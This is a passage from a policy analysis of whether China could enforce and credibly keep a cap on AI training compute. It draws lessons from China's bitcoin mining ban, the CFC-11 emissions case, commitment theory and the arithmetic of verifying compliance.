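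During the wind-down, existing mines had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, while businesses in those provinces normally paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan in total for electricity. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so a surcharge that size could close a mine without an inspector visiting. But for the 97 GWh training run in the earlier example, even Sichuan's surcharge would come to about 194 million yuan, or 2 percent of the 10 billion yuan the company hoped to gain.

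Some miners posed as cloud-computing companies or data centers to avoid supervision, according to an article on Huanqiu. Officials responded by making data-center operators partly responsible for what their customers did. In June 2022, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's planning commission told operators to check their sites for mining, including by customers, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record. Beijing could demand similar pledges under a compute cap, although operators would find forbidden training harder to spot than mining.

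Courts helped by refusing to enforce mining contracts. In one case, a Beijing court declared a contract void and alerted planners in Sichuan, who quickly had the mines demolished. But the planners learned of those mines only because of a lawsuit between two companies.

The best-known official punished in connection with mining was Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province. The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021, partly for supporting a mining company, and in August 2023 a court in Hangzhou imposed a life sentence for bribery and abuse of power. The company had run more than 160,000 machines and used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to Chinese accounts of the case, officials had falsified statistical reports to hide this. But most of this happened before the national ban, and Xiao had also taken about 125 million yuan in bribes. The case is a warning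 to officials who help miners, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing punishes officials who simply fail to look for them.

State ownership evidently did not guarantee compliance with the mining ban, since some of the miners belonged to the state. In November 2021, two months after the national notice, the NDRC said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned entities, which could face punitive electricity charges, Forkast reports. The commission had also held a video conference to press local governments to do more, according to China Daily.

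### What the mining data show

Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from the public ledger. The Bitcoin software sets a difficulty, *D*, such that finding a block takes about *D* × 2³² guesses on average. Therefore

hashrate ≈ *D* × 2³² ÷ average seconds between blocks

The software adjusts *D* about every two weeks to keep the interval near 600 seconds. If many machines switch off, blocks arrive more slowly and the estimate falls.

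Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point of the estimate at 57.47 EH/s on June 27, 2021. By December 21, the total was back to 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. Daily estimates are noisy, but a fall this large means that many machines did stop. Much of the recovery came from other countries. American capacity rose from 42.74 to 70.97 EH/s between August and January, so China's ban moved a lot of mining abroad rather than ending it.

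The ledger does not record where miners are, so the Cambridge researchers estimated each country's share from the location data of mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines and split the rewards. China's estimated share fell to zero in July and August 2021 and then jumped to 22.29 percent in September.

Neither figure is fully reliable. Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month. More likely, many had kept mining but used foreign internet addresses until they felt safe using Chinese ones again. The same method attributes 3.06 percent of mining to Germany, where the researchers know of no significant activity. The ban therefore closed much of the industry within weeks, but probably never all of it.

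More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Its estimates combine pool data with data on machine sales and the use of mining software (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of the world's hashrate at 14.1 percent, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2 percent for the third quarter of 2026. ForkLog gives the shares for the two quarters in between.

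| Period | China's share | Capacity in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | 0 percent | 0 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3 percent | 30 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1 percent | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1 percent | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
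| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7 percent | about 125 EH/s | ForkLog |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0 percent | 120 EH/s | ForkLog |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2 percent | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

The two organizations use different methods, so the estimated fall in China's share since 2022 is approximate. China's mining capacity has nearly tripled over the same period, though newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity.

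Sales of mining machines support the view that mining has revived in China. According to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025), Canaan, the world's second-largest maker of the machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. An unnamed source put the share above half in the second quarter of 2025. American tariffs had disrupted Canaan's US sales, which would raise China's share even if Chinese sales did not grow. The research firm CryptoQuant separately estimated that China had 15 to 20 percent of the world's mining.

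Two of the causes of mining's return also appear in the AI data-center boom. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region had electricity it could not send elsewhere, and a source at a machine maker said that indebted local governments had overbuilt data centers, leaving surplus power and computing. This spare capacity later gave some cities a reason to accept miners despite the ban.

Recent mining machines typically use 20 joules per trillion guesses, so 115 EH/s takes about 2,300 megawatts, some fifty times the load of the 45-megawatt training site in the earlier examples. Miners can spread this load over hundreds of remote sites because each machine works independently, whereas a training run needs thousands of closely connected chips. Still, it is hard to believe that local power companies and officials know nothing about banned computing on this scale.

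### The crackdown returns

Central officials returned to the subject in late 2025, when the People's Bank of China convened other agencies to discuss virtual-currency speculation (*A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*). In December, inspectors went to Xinjiang. Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, estimated that at least 400,000 machines had shut down and that the global hash rate had fallen by 100 EH/s.

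TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found a much smaller effect. The steepest losses were at two pools that mainly serve North America, where cold weather had led miners to cut power use. Pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 EH/s, but most recovered within days. Only one, SpiderPool, stayed about 20 EH/s lower. Some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off while the inspectors were there and restarted when they left. If so, the inspections were more disruptive than the lasting loss suggests, but less effective at stopping mining.

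TheEnergyMag concludes that officials had tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept quiet, and that boasting on social media may have provoked the inspections. Its earlier article, *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), had reported unconfirmed rumors of previous raids.

In February 2026, eight agencies issued a new notice on virtual currencies with the State Council's approval. *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes it as another round of crackdowns. The notice again required provinces to find and close existing mines and prevent new ones, according to *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026). Some mines were therefore probably still operating four and a half years after the national ban.

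For more than four years, Beijing had forbidden people to use mining machines while allowing companies to sell them. Canaan had told Reuters that making and selling the machines in China was legal. iTiger's *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations* reports that, under the notice, manufacturers may no longer provide sales services within the country.

The results so far are modest. Philpot credits enforcement in Xinjiang for the 8 percent fall in Chinese capacity over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while American capacity grew by 7 percent. But the price of bitcoin had halved, and in the latest quarter China lost about 4 percent of its capacity, less than the 6.3 percent lost worldwide. China's share of world capacity has risen slightly since the February notice, so falling profits may have closed more Chinese mines this year than officials did.

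### CFC-11 and the secret factories

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make insulating foam for buildings and refrigerators. China reported that it had ended production in 2007, and a worldwide ban took effect in 2010. Afterwards, the gas should have leaked out of old foam at a slowly declining rate. Sunlight gradually destroys CFC-11 in the upper atmosphere, so scientists can estimate emissions from a simple balance:

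emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements of CFC-11 in the air at remote sites around the world. The concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. The paper estimates that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

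Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, and simulations suggested that the true increase might be as little as half that size. But circulation could not explain everything. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again, but they could not identify the country with confidence.

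The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked for the buyers, and in 2018 companies in ten Chinese provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make foam. The group later noted in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that the foam industry was concentrated in the areas that scientists had by then identified as sources of the emissions.

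That work came from Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. CFC-11 concentrations rose when wind carried polluted air from China over a station. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions best fitted the measurements.

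Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The increase, most of which came from Shandong and Hebei, made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

The method could not identify individual factories or show where the rest of the increase came from. According to The Conversation (2019), the networks that detect regional emissions have gaps. Eastern China happens to be upwind of two good stations, but a similar violation in a region without such stations might have appeared only as an unexplained change in the global total.

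### China's response and the fall in emissions

Chinese environmental officials began a nationwide inspection campaign within weeks of the 2018 study. They checked more than 1,000 foam companies and found CFC-11 at about ten. They also closed some illegal production sites and placed inspectors at plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11.

Ten offenders seem too few to explain thousands of tonnes of emissions a year. Many companies may have stopped before the inspectors came, or hidden what they were doing. One manager told the Environmental Investigation Agency that the local environmental bureau phoned before city inspections so that the factory could shut down for the visit.

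The campaign did not stop everyone. An insulation company in Deqing, Zhejiang province, bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 between August 2017 and June 2019, continuing for a year after the violation became world news. In 2020, a court fined the company 700,000 yuan and sentenced its legal representative to ten months in prison.

Even so, emissions fell quickly. Two studies in *Nature* in February 2021 measured the decline. One found that global annual emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average before the increase. The other, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), found that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly less than before 2013.

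The regional study also covered chemicals connected with CFC-11 production, including carbon tetrachloride. Their emissions were unexpectedly high after 2013 and fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This is strong evidence that factories in the region had made new CFC-11, and it suggests that they cut production in 2017 and 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have begun before the first study was published in May 2018, perhaps because of wider pollution inspections in northern China. International exposure was probably important, but it may not have been the only cause.

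Nobody has shown that the central government approved of the CFC-11 production. Small companies were saving money by using a cheap, effective chemical, and some had local protection, which is consistent with a violation that the central government did not authorize. Foreign governments could judge China partly by its response once the violation became public, and they could use air samples to check whether emissions fell.

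### Why violations return after a campaign

Both crackdowns relied on campaign-style enforcement, the approach behind CAC's drives against AI products. In a campaign, Beijing tells local officials which of their many instructions currently matters most. Police, planners and power companies work together, and a mayor who normally protects a business has a strong reason to stop. This is how Beijing was able to close much of the world's largest cryptocurrency mining industry in a few weeks.

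Officials cannot treat every problem as the top priority for long. When inspectors leave, the chance of detection (*p* in the earlier deterrence formula) falls, but the profit (*G*) stays the same. For mining, *G* grew because bitcoin reached a record price in October 2025.

Violators can also plan around a campaign. A miner who switches off for two weeks loses about 4 percent of a year's output, a small loss compared with having the machines seized. An AI developer could do the same and lose even less, since it can save its progress. A 90-day training run with a two-week pause would take 104 days and produce an equally good model.

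The CFC-11 crackdown had advantages that the mining ban lacked. Foam companies could switch to other chemicals, so most of them could obey without closing. Inspectors could concentrate on the few plants that supplied the main ingredient. Scientists in South Korea and Japan also kept measuring CFC-11 after the campaign ended, and Chinese officials knew that these scientists would notice if emissions rose again. In contrast, officials did not restrict the supply of mining machines until 2026, and miners had no legal substitute for their business. China had not promised other countries that it would stop mining, so no treaty partner complained when mining returned.

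Routine supervision could make a ban last, but it is expensive and gives local officials less to show their superiors than a dramatic series of raids. The 2021 studies covered only one year of low CFC-11 emissions, so they could not show how long the improvement would last.

### How similar a compute cap would be

A compute cap would be harder to check from outside than either ban:

| | Bitcoin mining | CFC-11 | Large training run |
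|---|---|---|---|
| Public trace | Total hashrate | Gas in the air | None comparable |
| What outsiders still have to find out | Country and site | Factory, and sometimes country | Whether the run took place at all |
| Minimum equipment | One machine | A small chemical workshop | Thousands of linked chips |
| Delay before outsiders noticed a change | Days | About five years | Possibly until the model's release |

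Miners cannot earn bitcoins without adding to the public ledger, and a foam factory cannot easily keep CFC-11 out of the atmosphere, while an AI developer can keep a finished model on its own machines. Satellite images of the site would not show that it had trained one. Even a trace as good as the one for CFC-11 would be too slow, because a developer could complete twenty consecutive 90-day training runs in the five years it took.

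An AI cap would have far fewer possible violators than the mining ban. If 400,000 mining machines produce 100 EH/s, as Kong's figures imply, China has about 460,000 machines to find, and a miner can put a few of them in almost any shed with power. Officials enforcing an AI cap could start with the 42 large AI clusters in the official count. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would cost close to $1 billion. A company cannot spend that much without banks, suppliers and a power company noticing, and it would lose far more than a miner if officials seized the equipment.

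Beijing could therefore supervise large clusters as it supervised carbon tetrachloride plants, by stationing inspectors on site. Five inspectors at each of the 42 sites would make a staff of 210. They would still miss chips that a company had never declared, but supervising these sites would be a far smaller task than policing every foam maker or miner in China, and it would not require a new campaign each time violations returned.

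The same concentration also has a drawback, because stopping one of the largest AI clusters could set back a national champion, while closing a small mine harms its owner and perhaps a local power company. The NDRC justified the mining ban partly by arguing that mining contributed little to the economy. It could hardly make that argument about AI. A cluster's owner would also have much better access to senior officials than a miner in Xinjiang.

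In the CFC-11 case, foreign scientists also helped Beijing by revealing a violation that its own inspectors had missed or local officials had hidden. A central government enforcing a compute cap would have no outside measurements like those from the Gosan station to show that its reports from the provinces were wrong.

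## Whether the leadership would hold itself to a limit

Better information would help Beijing catch companies that broke a cap on training compute, but it would not stop Beijing from lifting the cap or breaking it in secret. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A leadership strong enough to impose a limit on everyone else can also remove it, and other governments know this when they decide whether to sign an agreement.

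### Giving up the freedom to change course

One remedy is to make the penalty for breaking a promise so large that nobody expects it to be broken. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can believe that $16,000 is the limit.

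Promises need a means of enforcement to be credible. Schelling notes that the "right" to be sued is one of a corporation's legal privileges, because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. China's leaders cannot offer a rival a similar way to enforce their promises. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and in 2016 Beijing rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea, even though China had joined the treaty that gave the tribunal its authority.

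A government can also stake its reputation on a promise, but only if others can see both what it promised and what it did. The text of a compute cap could be public, but outsiders would see little of a secret training run. Schelling advises attaching threats to visible acts, such as by punishing people for carrying weapons and not just for using them. An AI agreement could similarly limit how many chips a company may link together, which is easier to check than what the chips are doing. Beijing would then risk its reputation as soon as it built an oversized cluster.

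### Constraints on rulers

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) write that a ruler can become trustworthy by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They find that a good record has rarely been enough, because rulers short of money eventually broke their promises.

Their main case is seventeenth-century England. In 1604 and 1605, the Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891 for a year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the wealthy, to change its agreements. Government borrowing then grew more than tenfold in nine years, evidently because lenders trusted the Crown more now that it had less power.

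China has no comparable check on its leaders. The National People's Congress, its legislature, could write a compute cap into law, but it follows the Party leadership. In March 2018, it removed the two-term limit on the presidency from the constitution by 2,958 votes to two. The leadership could have a law on AI amended at least as easily.

Giving more institutions a veto would not necessarily help. Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that whether such vetoes make a government more credible depends on the interests of the groups involved. The NDRC and MIIT are both promoting computing, so they would be unlikely to defend a cap that the leadership wanted to drop.

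Beijing would therefore have to rely mostly on reputation, which works as long as leaders care enough about the future. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping an agreement is worth 10 points a year to the leadership and breaking it brings a single gain of 50. Leaders who value each year at 90 percent of the one before would put the future benefits they would lose at 90 points and keep the agreement, while leaders who value each year at 80 percent of the one before would put them at 40 and break it.

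North and Weingast find that rulers discount the future heavily when their survival is at stake, which is why European monarchs so often defaulted during major wars. A crisis over Taiwan, or a belief that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, could have the same effect on Beijing. Medieval kings also broke their commitments when they found another source of money. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews once Italian merchants were operating there on a larger scale. China could likewise become more willing to break a commitment if it had a domestic supply of advanced chips.

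### Punishment at home

Leaders may also keep their word because their own public would punish them for breaking it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which a leader who backs down suffers an "audience cost" that grows as the public confrontation continues. The model suggests that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, because their leaders face stronger audiences at home.

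Some authoritarian leaders may also face audience costs for backing down. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks, 2008) sets out three conditions: people at home must be able to punish the leader, they must dislike the leader backing down, and foreigners must be able to see this.

China has sometimes met these conditions through street protests. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) explains that anti-foreign protests can turn against the government and that suppressing them does it political harm. By allowing them, Beijing shows foreigners that making a concession would be dangerous for it. It let crowds protest in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but held them back in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss finds that how Beijing handled the protests influenced American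 views of China's resolve.

Survey evidence also suggests that Chinese citizens care about broken promises. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, ran experiments with 5,375 adults. In the experiment closest to a treaty, 2,114 people read about a hypothetical UN peacekeeping mission. Some read that China had stayed out, and others that it had promised troops and then either failed to send them or withdrew them early. The broken promise raised disapproval by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and most of those who explained their disapproval mentioned China's international reputation.

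A secret violation of an AI limit would probably not provoke this reaction. The people in the experiment disapproved because they learned of the broken promise from the survey, but nobody would tell the Chinese public about a hidden training run. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, stress the media's role in creating audience costs, and Chinese censors could remove foreign reports of a violation. Almost all the officials who knew would be Party members, who seem to be more forgiving. When Li and Chen asked about military threats that China failed to carry out, disapproval rose by 6.3 points among Party members and 11 points among everyone else.

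Nationalism could even make a violation popular. The protests that Weiss studied make it harder for Beijing to give way to foreigners, and many Chinese people might see a compute cap as a concession to Washington.

The wording of a promise would also matter. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports that Chinese citizens disapprove of inaction after an explicit threat but approve of vague bluster. If promises work similarly, Xi would face very little public disapproval for breaking his pledge to keep AI under human control, and more for breaking a numerical cap, provided that the violation became public.

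### Does Beijing intend to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg would consider most of this irrelevant because they claim that Beijing intends to cheat. They infer this intent from how China and other authoritarian governments have behaved, and cite no document, official or defector as evidence.

On trade, they say Beijing has taken the benefits of agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations, and they cite an article about the decline of Lucent, an American telecom equipment maker. The comparison is relevant because AI is also an industry that Beijing wants to protect. But a country that trains a model it cannot control might endanger itself, which is not usually a risk of breaking a trade rule.

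They also cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. Both are good reasons for caution, but neither involves a Chinese promise about AI or chips. China never agreed to obey American export controls, and no AI agreement prohibited the hacking.

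A closer precedent is the pledge that Xi and President Barack Obama made in September 2015 not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Like an AI limit, it covered secret activity that each government could easily deny. Detected Chinese intrusions had begun to fall before the pledge. By late 2018, when relations were much worse, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. This record supports the skeptics' distrust, though China may have meant to keep the pledge at first and later lost interest in it.

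Dodge and Hochberg also recall that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and failed to act. That failure is a reason to agree on penalties in advance, but it does not show that violations are impossible to detect.

Their other argument, that China wants a treaty because it is behind, partly undercuts the claim that it intends to cheat. If American restraint helps China catch up, Beijing would lose that help if it were caught cheating, because the United States would return to developing AI at full speed. Beijing would have reason to cheat only if it expected to hide the violation or to gain more from it than from American restraint.

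### What China would lose by breaking a limit

A less hostile view is that countries keep agreements as long as they benefit from doing so. China might want a limit because it would hold back a stronger rival and because its leaders fear losing control of AI.

The evidence of such fear is mixed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), two visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai give different impressions. Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thinks Chinese policy is starting to extend beyond social stability to the dangers of advanced models. Graylin found that Chinese labs mostly treated safety as a compliance issue and rarely made loss of control a priority. He thinks proposals based on that danger are unlikely to get far, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects.

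The leadership's choice resembles that of a company deciding whether to risk an illegal training run. It has reason to keep a limit when

*q* × *S* > *A*

where *q* is the chance that other governments detect a violation, *S* is everything China would lose if they did, and *A* is the advantage it would gain from the violation.

This calculation could change during a long agreement. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal published by the campaign group ControlAI, starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. One objection, raised in 2025, is that China would have more reason to defect as it became self-sufficient in chips. It has to protect its access to foreign suppliers while it depends on them, but sanctions would hurt less once it could make equally good chips at home. The proposal deals with countries that break the rules, but only in a later phase, when the treaty system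 is in place.

The numbers below are invented to show how the argument works:

| | China depends on foreign chips | China makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value of American restraint | 40 | 40 |
| Value of foreign chips and trade | 60 | 10 |
| Total China would lose if caught (*S*) | 100 | 50 |
| Advantage from breaking the limit (*A*) | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter it | more than 30 percent | more than 60 percent |

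If the real chance of detection were 50 percent, China would comply with the limit while it needed foreign chips and break it once it no longer needed them, even if its leaders' character and intentions stayed the same.

Fear of losing control would lower the threshold. If it cut the advantage of a forbidden model from 30 to 15, the threshold for a self-sufficient China would fall back to 30 percent. The advantage might also be smaller than Americans tend to assume. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same collection as Graylin and Triolo, thinks Beijing's commitment to open AI implies that it does not see a lead of a few months as decisive.

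The agreement could be in more danger if China succeeded in catching up. If China then valued American restraint at only 10, it would have just 20 points at stake, and even certain detection would not deter it from cheating for an advantage of 30.

China is not yet in the situation described in the table's second column. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that training frontier models still relied largely on Nvidia hardware in other countries. According to projections in the US Congress, China will make a chip equivalent to the H200 in 2028. Chinese contacts thought the country was about five years from having its own usable machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chip patterns. A 20-year agreement would probably outlast most of the leverage that chips give Washington.

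Beijing may already value some foreign chips less than the table assumes, since it made companies cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and held up imports of the H200. Its requests may be a better guide to what it would hate to lose. Graylin most often heard requests for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Chinese contacts also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

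### Making a limit expensive to drop

The simplest step would be to publish the cap as a law with a precise number and named penalties. The leadership could still repeal it, but a public repeal would warn other governments. To break the law in secret, it would have to order officials and engineers to do something they knew was illegal, and some of them might talk. An exemption for state secrets, like the one in Inner Mongolia's energy reviews, would remove much of this benefit.

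Dismantling equipment is closer to what Schelling had in mind, because it takes time and money to reverse. China could break up every cluster above an agreed size and remove the fast links between the chips. If it needed six months to rebuild them, other governments would have up to six months to notice and respond. Scrapping a single cluster would barely limit China, since it has so much other capacity. Old chips also lose value quickly, so Beijing could make a show of destroying machines it was about to replace. Dismantling enough to matter would be hard to reconcile with MIIT's target of quadrupling AI capacity by 2030.

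The two governments could also begin with small, reversible steps. Schelling observes that a large threat is easier to believe when it is divided into many small ones, because the side making it can use the first few violations to prove that it will respond. Graylin suggests a conditional trial in which Washington takes a few nonsensitive Chinese companies off its lists, and also proposes a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of model tests that both countries recognize. The precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. Skeptics object that delisting would give China real capabilities in return for goodwill. A trial would limit that loss, but it would be weak evidence of how Beijing would behave when much more was at stake.

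An agreement is more likely to hold when its benefits arrive gradually. Suppose Washington offers chips and trade worth 60 points, as in the table's first column. If it delivers everything on the first day, Beijing can break the limit the next day and keep it all. If it instead delivers 6 points every quarter, Beijing still has 42 points to lose after the third delivery. Beijing's incentive to comply shrinks as the last delivery approaches, so the benefits should have no fixed end date.

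Rented computing power would suit such an arrangement better than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes but cannot recall hardware it has sold. Beijing would dislike the terms because it has spent years trying to escape this kind of dependence, and it would worry that a future American government might cut off access even if China had complied.

### The same test for the United States

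Chinese distrust of American promises is more than a negotiating tactic. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would honor an agreement. They can point to recent examples. In 2018, President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. American AI policy has also changed abruptly. Dodge and Hochberg note that in May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the Biden administration's AI chip export rule two days before it was due to take effect.

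An American president can bind a successor more firmly than Xi can, by persuading Congress to pass the cap as a law that the next president could not repeal alone. But Stasavage's point about vetoes applies here too, because Congress would protect a cap only while enough of its members wanted one, and Graylin sees no political coalition in Washington that could sustain an agreement. Without a law, a cap would rest on executive powers, which can be strong but short-lived. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release, and another letter could lift such a restriction just as easily.

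American incentives are no more reassuring. The United States designs the leading chips and does not need China to sell it any, so it is closer to the table's second column than to the first. It is also ahead, which makes Chinese restraint less valuable to it. By the same arithmetic, it might take a higher chance of being caught to hold Washington to a limit it had come to dislike than to hold Beijing to one.

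American institutions make a secret violation riskier. Employees can go to journalists or Congress, and companies can challenge the government in court, although a classified military program might avoid all of these checks. The United States is therefore more likely than China to abandon a limit openly, after an election. China is more likely to break one secretly while remaining in the agreement, and Washington might not find out about a training run until the model was finished.

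## Proving compliance to foreign governments

Foreign governments might not believe a Chinese report that nobody had broken a compute cap, even if it were true. In 1993, American officials suspected that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and they did not believe China's denial. The dispute ended only after inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and found none of the chemicals.

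State control would make inspections easier to arrange. Beijing could order every large data center to declare its chips, admit foreign inspectors and install monitoring equipment. An American company can insist on a warrant before chemical weapons inspectors enter its plant, while a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting an order from Beijing. But if Beijing were behind a violation, it could use the same control to make the grid company's meter readings, the telecom carrier's records and the engineers' testimony support a false report.

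### How much a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean report should change a foreign government's mind:

confidence afterwards = (*c* × *a*) ÷ (*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*)

where *c* is its confidence in China's compliance beforehand, *a* is the chance of a clean report if China complies, and *b* is the chance of a clean report if it does not. Suppose Washington starts out 80 percent confident, and a compliant China would get a clean report 98 percent of the time, with mistakes accounting for the rest. These figures and the ones in the table are invented.

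| Evidence | Chance of a clean result despite a violation | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Official report, if the danger is a state-backed violation | 95 percent | 80.5 percent |
| Official report, if the danger is an unauthorized violation | 40 percent | 91 percent |
| Independent inspection | 30 percent | 93 percent |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.784 ÷ (0.784 + 0.19), or about 0.80. The report is almost worthless as evidence because Beijing would issue it whether or not a violation had occurred. It is much stronger evidence against an unauthorized violation, which Beijing would want to find and would often report.

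Washington would probably worry about both unauthorized and state-backed violations. If it initially put the chance of each at 10 percent, a clean report would raise its confidence in China's compliance from 80 percent to about 85. The chance of an unauthorized violation would fall to about 4 percent, while the chance of a state-backed one would stay at about 10. Better domestic enforcement would further reduce only the chance of an unauthorized violation.

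Additional records would add little assurance if Beijing could coordinate what they show. Suppose Washington added electricity and telecom records to the evidence it already had, and each of the three sources had a 40 percent chance of missing a violation that Beijing had not authorized. If their errors were independent, three clean results would raise Washington's confidence in China's compliance from about 80 percent to about 98 percent. If Beijing had a 95 percent chance of successfully coordinating all three sources to hide a violation, the same results would leave that confidence at about 80 percent.

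A report of a violation would be more informative. On the same assumptions, it would mean a 74 percent chance of an unauthorized violation, a 20 percent chance of a false alarm and only a 6 percent chance of a state-backed violation. Beijing might therefore gain some trust by reporting companies it had caught, although it could also sacrifice a small company to make its other reports look honest.

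*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that a government can show foreigners its laws and even its enforcement actions, but would struggle to prove that it was not secretly acting against those laws. China could publish a cap on AI computing and punish ten companies for exceeding it, yet still secretly allow an eleventh to do so.

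Independent inspections are better evidence only if inspectors reach the right place in time. If a forbidden run were under way at one of the 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips in the official count, inspectors who visited ten of them at random during the run would miss it 76 percent of the time, even if they made no mistakes on site. A clean result would raise confidence in compliance to only 84 percent. Inspectors would have to visit 30 clusters to reduce the miss rate to 30 percent. Even visiting every declared site would not catch a run at an undeclared one.

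### Why governments refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models bargaining between a country that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to monitor it. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating too risky, but not learn so much about the country's weaknesses that the rival would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the country can safely allow, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides.

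In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected country could safely let inspectors see everything. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to arms control in the model than distrust. But the argument assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which is more plausible for missiles than for a training run that a developer could move or split up.

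Iraq shows how damaging the conflict between openness and security can be. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had concealed the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how he was guarded. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this misreading contributed to the 2003 war.

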